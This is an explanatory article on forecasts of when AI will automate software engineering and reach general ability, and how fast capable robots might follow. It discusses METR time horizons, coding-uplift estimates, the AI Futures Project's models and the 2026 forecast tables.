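# When AI will automate coding and reach general ability, and how fast robotics would follow

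## What do these forecasts predict, and how are they linked?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. People have been trying to predict its arrival for decades. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to match people by 2010. Today's forecasts start from large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can now also write and run code, operate other software and work through long tasks on their own. Because of these models, forecasters now also predict when AI will take over software engineering at the companies that develop it, which they expect to happen before general AI. Many also argue that general AI could, soon after it arrives, use robots to do almost any physical work.

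The dates come from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels of experts, prediction websites and a few small groups that build mathematical models of AI progress. One of these groups, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of an AI company that automates its own research, in April 2025. The group has revised its dates several times since. Coding comes first in most such accounts because AI research consists largely of writing and running programs, so an AI that programs well can help build its successor.

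### The coding milestones

An automated coder is an AI so good at software engineering that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this more precisely with a thought experiment in which a present-day AI company removes all its human coders and gives the AI 5% of its computing power. The AI counts as an automated coder if the work goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI. It could be slower than people at some kinds of code if it made up the time on others, but a necessary task that it could not do at all would hold up the whole project.

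Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human engineers. In the AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo put uplift at about 2x, meaning engineers do the same work in half the time. A commenter on that update pointed out that even a large uplift does not amount to an automated coder, since it multiplies the output of human engineers and would produce nothing without them.

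The scenario *AI 2027* used a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this by two conditions. The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, again on 5% of its computing power, and each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 agents, each doing in an hour what takes its best engineer 30 hours. The AI Futures Project has since made the automated coder its main coding milestone, so the dates in its 2025 and 2026 forecasts do not always refer to the same event.

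Neither milestone requires the AI to have research taste, the skill of deciding which experiments are worth running. In the AI Futures Project's scheme, an AI that can code and matches the best human researcher's taste would make human AI researchers obsolete. This stage falls between the automated coder and general AI.

### General AI

Forecast dates for general AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 and used two wordings. The pooled answers gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but an even chance that they could do the same for every occupation only by 2116. The date for occupations was 69 years later, though it should have been no later than the date for tasks, because an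 occupation is a bundle of tasks and machines that beat people at every task could also do every job.

The question behind the occupations date was when the machines "could be built", whether or not employers would use them, as Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*. That definition does not support the reading by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that the date also requires economic deployment. The gap seems to come from the phrasing, which is a reason to distrust any comparison between forecasts that are worded differently.

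More recent forecasts define their targets in detail. The AI Futures Project forecasts when top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The system must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that its developer kept for internal use could meet the TED-AI definition but not this one.

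Both of these definitions exclude physical work. The 2023 survey included it, since "every task" covers plumbing and surgery, which a machine could do only with a very capable robot body. Some questions on the prediction website Metaculus also include a robotics test, as Sarma and colleagues note. Asking how long capable robots would take to follow general AI makes sense only if the definition of general AI doesn't already require them.

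### Capable robots

"Capable robots" has no agreed definition, but it usually means machines that can do a wide range of physical jobs in places designed for people, without an engineer preparing each job in advance. Much of that work is manipulation, which means grasping, moving and assembling objects with a robot arm or hand.

There are four basic ways to control a robot, and many systems mix them. Most factory arms repeat a path that an engineer has programmed, which works as long as every part arrives in the same place. In teleoperation, a person steers the robot from a distance, perhaps with a headset and hand controllers, and supplies the perception and judgement. Recordings of these sessions can be used to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), a specialist neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into movements.

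Researchers can also control a robot with a general-purpose model that wasn't designed for robots, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The model receives a camera image, writes code or picks a command such as "move the gripper ten centimetres left", then uses a new image to correct any errors. It has much broader knowledge than a VLA, but each step can take seconds, so engineers often leave fast movements to a VLA or conventional control software.

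Three events in robotics may lie years apart: a robot does a task in a laboratory, a robot does it reliably enough to sell, and robots become numerous enough to change the economy. News reports tend to treat them as one. Sarma and colleagues make the same distinction for AI in general, between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it transforms society.

A robot that folds shirts correctly 95% of the time is good enough for an impressive video, provided no one is controlling it remotely. In a laundry that folds 1,000 shirts a day, it would fail 50 times a day, and a person would have to stand by to fix the mistakes. Reducing that to one failure a day would require a success rate of 99.9%. Even then, a manufacturer that sold 10,000 of these robots a year would have put only 100,000 to work after a decade. The United States, by comparison, has more than 160 million workers.

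The delay between such stages can be long. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories which found that productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electric power. They add that software can spread far faster, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Robots fall between the two, because a company can copy their software overnight but has to manufacture each robot.

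### How to read a forecast

These forecasters spread probability over many years, and the single year in a headline is only one summary of the forecast. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which that chance is 10% and 90%. The mode is the most likely year.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when the automated coder would arrive, with a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates, but the shape of the distribution is typical. The 10th percentile is five years before the median and the 90th is more than fifty years after it, because the event cannot happen in the past but could take almost any length of time to arrive. In such a distribution, the mode is usually earlier than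 the median.

Journalists have missed that difference. *AI 2027* placed the superhuman coder in 2027, which was among the most likely years in its authors' models, although Lifland's median at the time was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. When the AI Futures Project published new results at the end of 2025, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers compared the old mode with the new model's later date and reported a delay. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected them. Its dates had moved later, but by less than that comparison implied.

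Other forecasters give the chance of an event by a fixed date. Brendan Halstead, also of the AI Futures Project, gave the automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which puts Halstead's median before 2030. These figures are lower than the 70% and nearly 90% from the group's mathematical model because they include a correction for what the model might be missing.

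The answers also depend on whether the question asks for a date or a probability. In the 2023 survey, half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and their median answer was 20. The other half gave the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Adamczewski advises against quoting the median year alone, and suggests giving two points on the curve of probability over time, along with the spread of opinion. After pooling the questions on tasks and occupations, Adamczewski finds that the median expert gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048. A quarter of the experts put that chance below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

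Most forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious supply chain disruption. Since mid-2026 the AI Futures Project has given dates that apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen also has to include the chance of a slowdown. For example, if an event has a 60% chance of happening by some year without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays it past that year, the overall chance is 45%.

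The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

### The chain from coding to robots

The argument that robots would soon follow automated coding has five parts:

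1. AI automates coding.
2. Automated coding speeds up AI research.
3. Faster research leads to general AI.
4. General AI can control robots and do robotics research.
5. Factories then turn out robots in large numbers, partly with robot labour.

Each claim can fail even if all the earlier ones hold. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 33% chance of holding. That figure would apply only to this route. A failed link may only cause a delay, and robots could also improve without general AI, for instance through better VLAs.

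Coding may be hard to automate fully because real projects are messier than benchmarks. Lifland and Jurkovic list how work at an AI company differs: programs have more than 500,000 lines, goals are vague, results have no ready-made checks, and several projects depend on one another.

Even if AI masters all this, research may not speed up in proportion, because experiments need computing power, which faster coding does not supply. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers broadly agreed on a path from coding help, through AI that handles parts of a project, to AI that runs complete research cycles, but they differed widely on when and how fast this would happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the progress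 of 2018–2024 would be repeated in two years. They put it at only 18%, even assuming AI that outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

Less evidence supports the step from AI that can do AI research to general AI. An AI could excel at designing and training other AIs but still lack the knowledge of a good lawyer or doctor. The AI Futures Project's model converts skill at AI research into general skill, but the group calls this conversion very rough.

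The blog Second Thoughts states the optimistic view that highly capable robots will follow "within a few years at most" once AI can handle most knowledge work. A reader asked how plausible this was, given that more than a quarter of US output comes from industries heavy in physical labour. The author replied that robot software was already advancing with the methods behind language models, that AI able to do knowledge work would speed it up further, and that investment would increase sharply once the goal looked close. The author was less sure about the hardware and called the whole answer "handwaving".

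Building large numbers of robots would then depend on factories, materials and time. Some forecasters expect an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves and physical production grows very quickly. In ten years, a stock of 10,000 robots would pass 10 million if it doubled every year, but would reach only 40,000 if it doubled every five years. The AI Futures Project's model can't be used to choose between such rates because it leaves out the automation of hardware research and production. Lifland accounts for these by judgement, reasoning that they take longer to get going than software research but might matter within a year.

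## How much software engineering can AI do today?

AI can already do a large part, but not all, of a software engineer's work. In late 2023, the best model solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a test made up of real problems from open-source projects. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved 93.9%, as Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark notes in *Automating AI Research*.

AI can also build some large programs from scratch. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model directed more than 1,000 subagents, AI agents that each do part of a job. After eight days it had a working system that starts up on a laptop, with file storage, windows, a login screen and drivers for the keyboard and network.

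Both kinds of task suited AI because running the code shows whether it works. Much of the work at an AI company can't be checked so quickly, which explains much of the disagreement about how close AI is to becoming an automated coder.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. When a model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours.

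METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It defines the task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives a single slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). An AI agent then tries each task six times.

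Next, METR fits the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* sets how steep the drop is. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

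A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. If the same curve held up to 99%, the 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

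A model with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on many of them. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the measure. At the time, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

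These numbers are less exact than they look. The set of 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026 included 31 that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Using that set, METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an uncertainty range of under three hours to over twelve. The range for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours, according to journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that its results above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

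The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's switch to the January set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower on it and recent ones higher. Better data would be expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

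### Test tasks and real work

METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a professional's day of work. Its testers start out not knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and an engineer who knows the code might finish the same job much sooner. The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. When METR's researchers judged the AI's work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, its performance dropped substantially.

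In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin draws on METR's own list of differences between its benchmark tasks and real work. In the benchmark, the AI doesn't have to coordinate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to economise on a scarce resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the task. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because AI has also become much better at the real work that AI companies give it.

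OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post, describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. In March, agents working without human intervention completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

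These rates are far below those on METR's tests. They imply that success inside OpenAI falls to 50% on tasks of about two or three hours, compared with up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. The gap is similar at 80% success. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach that rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while Claude Mythos Preview had already reached four hours on METR's chart in early 2026.

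Naam estimates that METR's measure, extrapolated to newer models, overstates the length of tasks AI can handle by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's models and 41 for Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and experts who know the field would take less time. By some estimates, they could be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, which would explain much of the gap but not all of it.

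A METR researcher's note from January 2026 reports that AI's time horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because AI perceived images poorly. A long time horizon for coding therefore doesn't establish general ability.

### How much AI speeds up engineers

Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers, avoids some of these problems because it concerns real work. Forecasters now extrapolate both uplift and time horizons. But 2026 estimates of uplift range from almost no speedup to 12x.

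The lowest estimates of uplift come from a study that METR reported in February 2026, which compared developers' work with and without AI and found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In its progress report that month, METR also notes that tasks have become harder to time, because many developers now run several agents at once and it is unclear how much of their time each task takes.

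Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In an April survey, the geometric mean of their answers was 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

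The 12x figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

People can also overestimate uplift by counting work they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer might use AI to build a tool in one hour that would have taken 40 hours by hand. That looks like a 40x speedup, but if the tool was only worth an hour of work, the engineer has gained very little.

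Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x across all the human labour in AI research, including planning experiments and interpreting results. Greenblatt's figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Estimates for coding and for all research labour can differ widely without contradicting each other. If an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes that half four times as fast, the whole week's work goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the week's work would go only twice as fast.

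METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment from late November that compared two generations of AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

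On this task, a newer model saved people a lot of time. Even the slower group had a capable AI, so the result doesn't measure how much faster people are with Fable 5 than with no AI. The task also had a simple numerical goal, and that kind of work suits AI best.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true factor could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, was a factor of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

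METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment with unusually good access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that growth in training computation was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could have been.

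Kokotajlo's mid-2026 estimate of 2x uplift for coding falls between the results of METR's study and Anthropic's survey. That seems reasonable for the time, because the study probably understates uplift and the survey probably overstates it. Models have improved since, so the current figure is probably higher, but the polls are too weak to show that it is close to 12x.

### AI's share of the code

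The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In an October securities filing, Anthropic said Claude's share for September was over 90%.

The figure measures only who wrote the code, so it doesn't mean the company could manage with a tenth of its engineers. Suppose an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run keeps failing, tells Claude which part of the program to rewrite, and then checks the result. Claude has written 100% of the code, but the fault would still be there without the engineer.

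The amount of code written is an equally poor guide. According to Anthropic's filing, its engineers each contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, but METR found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development Claude leads, which is closer to what matters for automation. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from about 1% in March, with people providing only high-level supervision. People were more closely involved in the remaining three quarters or so. The estimate deserves some caution because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, but the rise is too steep to dismiss easily as noise.

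OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The question resembles the definition of an automated coder, which is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The comparison is inexact because a research team also includes people who do more than write software, but the answer suggests that agents are already very valuable and still well short of that milestone.

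OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose when to scale up a system or release it. iXBT reports that most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra also came from people, although some researchers who worked on the models' initial training said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent.

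### What AI still does badly

AI agents' success rate at OpenAI varies widely by type of work. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 29% when building environments to train and test models and 25% when working on the software that runs finished models and serves them to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

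AI is also weak at debugging research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's tests of this skill, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Greenblatt attributes much of this unevenness to differences in how easily AI can check its work, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. When a program is easy to test, an AI can write the tests, run its code, fix whatever fails and repeat this for as long as its budget allows. Mistakes do little harm, because a later round will probably catch them. Companies can also train models on these tasks more easily, since the tests can supply the reward.

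Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Greenblatt tried two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of work. However, the code was low quality, and the AI tended to stop too early, so Greenblatt had to tell it to keep going and remind it which goals mattered most.

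The AI did much worse when Greenblatt asked it to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well. It made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days, or at most a little over a week. It had trouble finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, spent most of its effort on small adjustments, and lost time waiting for experiments to finish.

Greenblatt thinks relatively little AI research consists of tasks that are easy to check. To find out whether a change improves a large training run, a company may have to run an expensive experiment, and someone has to judge whether the experiment is worth running. AI can write an efficient version of an experiment once a researcher has specified it exactly, but that saves only part of the researcher's time.

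Greenblatt also guessed that time horizons on typical tasks inside AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests. OpenAI's later figures suggest a larger gap, which makes METR's time horizon an even less direct guide to what AI can do for a company.

Some of METR's November tests required judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

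These weaknesses may not last. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI was better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on problems with checkable answers. One of the OpenAI researchers in iXBT's report still felt more capable than AI of judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last long.

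## How do forecasters date the automation of coding?

Forecasters pick something they can measure, such as the length of task that AI can complete, and estimate when it will reach the level an automated coder would need. They calculate the date from that level and an assumed rate of growth, and most of the disagreement is about those two choices.

The AI Futures Project is unusually explicit about the choices in its model, and anyone can change them on its website. The model measures progress in effective compute, the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computation needed to train an equally good AI, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

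The model projects the leading company's effective compute from the growth of its computing power and staff, plus the help its researchers get from AI. It then compares the result with the effective compute an automated coder would require. The model repeats this calculation many times, using different inputs from ranges the forecasters consider plausible, to produce a spread of dates.

Nobody has built an automated coder, so forecasters have to estimate the required level by extrapolating a trend. The August post *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses three trends: time horizon, coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give each trend.

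### Time horizon

The model's first version, from December 2025, relied on METR's time horizons alone. Its main weakness is that nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo wondered at the time whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, so the choice between them moves the forecast date by about three years at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or six years at the older one of seven months.

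Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves his forecast for the automated coder about six months earlier.

The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that it is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas as it is on METR's tests. He had earlier expected a factor of four. For typical tasks inside AI companies, he estimates a horizon a third to a half as long as METR's figure. By these estimates, the choice of tasks can change the horizon by a factor of 40 to 60, or about 20 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

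Naam adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's trend will be too early unless the required horizon is long enough to allow for the growing gap.

### Superexponential growth

Forecasters also disagree about whether the time horizon trend is exponential, with every doubling taking the same time, or superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

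The AI Futures Project uses a simple version in which each doubling needs a fixed fraction, *d*, of the effective compute that the previous one needed. In calendar time, if the first doubling takes *T* months, all the doublings together take *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* + …, which adds up to *T* / (1 − *d*).

Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so that *d* is 0.9. The horizon then becomes infinite after 50 months. On an exponential trend, with every doubling taking five months, it would double only ten times in that period, growing roughly a thousandfold. The result is very sensitive to *d*. Raising *d* to 0.95 would double the time to 100 months.

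An infinite horizon means that the AI succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that people can do. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) argues that an AI much better than people at every kind of coding would probably meet that condition. If a finite amount of effective compute is enough to build such an AI, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

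The argument does little to establish when the curve starts to bend, and the date depends on that. Growth could stay close to exponential until just before the end. The authors consider this possible but less likely, because long tasks have more in common with each other than short ones do. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning and error correction, which carry over from one long project to another.

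Lifland estimated *d* by judging how hard successive doublings would be. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave about 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. The group chose a median of 0.92 for its new model, partly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. These estimates are intuitions about tasks far longer than any METR has timed, so the data can't yet show which value is right.

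In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to a purely exponential trend delayed the forecast arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the exponential trend gave 2030 instead.

### Coding uplift

In the same December post, Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if there were enough data. By August 2026 the group had some data, and it now gives uplift the most weight.

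The simplest version of the method uses three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, an uplift of 20x for the automated coder, and five months for "uplift minus one" to double. Subtracting one leaves only what AI adds, which is nothing at 1x, as much as the engineers produce without it at 2x, and twice that at 3x.

The time remaining is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

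months = *T* × log₂((*U*ₐ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

Here *T* is the doubling time, *U*₀ is the present uplift and *U*ₐ is the uplift of an automated coder. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months from August 2026, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. Uplift should reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, so forecasters can check the trend early.

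Changing the inputs moves the date by months or years:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift of an automated coder | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 8 months | 20x | June 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | May 2027 |
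| 1.2x | 8 months | 32x | June 2031 |

The 1.2x is the top of the range in METR's February study, and the 4x comes from Anthropic's April survey. The full model's median for an automated coder is 32x, but the authors think the true figure is a little lower. The eight-month doubling time is only an illustration.

The required uplift affects the forecast date least. Raising it from 20x to 40x delays the date by only five months, whereas plausible time horizons span a factor of more than a thousand. Present uplift and its doubling time matter more, and both are hard to measure.

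The doubling time is based mainly on Anthropic's two staff surveys. In the seven months between them, uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. However, Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was well ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by using the date when the trend would have produced a model that good, which gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five months, deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

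The surveys aren't strictly comparable either. The first figure is a median from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Small errors in the first figure also have a large effect on the corrected doubling time, because the figure is close to one. If uplift had been 1.5x at the time of the first survey, the doubling time would be almost five months instead of 3.5.

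If the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October is accurate, less than one doubling remains before 20x. At a five-month doubling time, the automated coder would arrive in early 2027. The method therefore depends heavily on whether engineers can judge their own speed.

Even a 20x uplift can fall short of full automation, because a company would get that uplift if AI did 95% of its coding instantly and people did the other 5% by hand.

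The full model assumes that AI will eventually master every coding task. It represents the share of tasks AI can do as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some tasks for people, which the authors consider unrealistic. They are probably right in the long run, but current data don't show how long the last few per cent will take.

The full model also allows uplift to grow faster as the automated coder approaches, but this acceleration changes the date much less than it would in a forecast based on time horizons. Suppose again that the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from 2x to 20x then takes 18 months, compared with 21 without the acceleration. Extending an 80% time horizon from four hours to 100 years of work takes 40 months instead of 78, because the shortening accumulates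 over nearly 16 doublings.

### Revenue

The third method uses revenue as a measure of capability. The AI Futures Project relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which has recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an automated coder.

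The required revenue is hard to guess because a company might have an automated coder for months before customers could buy it, or might earn a lot from less capable AI. If revenue grows 6x a year, a tenfold error in the guess moves the date by about 15 months.

Besides capability, revenue depends on things such as profit margins and how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expected a slowdown and used median estimates of 5x to 7x for current growth. The method's advantage is that it doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks or on engineers' opinions of their own productivity.

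### The August 2026 forecasts

After combining the methods and adding their own judgement, the three authors gave these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

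All three forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. The documentation for the group's earlier forecasts implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

The forecasters largely agree on the earliest plausible dates for an automated coder, but not on the latest. Kokotajlo gives a 90% chance that one arrives by April 2030, while Lifland gives just over 50%. They use the same model, so the difference comes from the inputs they chose and the adjustments they made afterwards.

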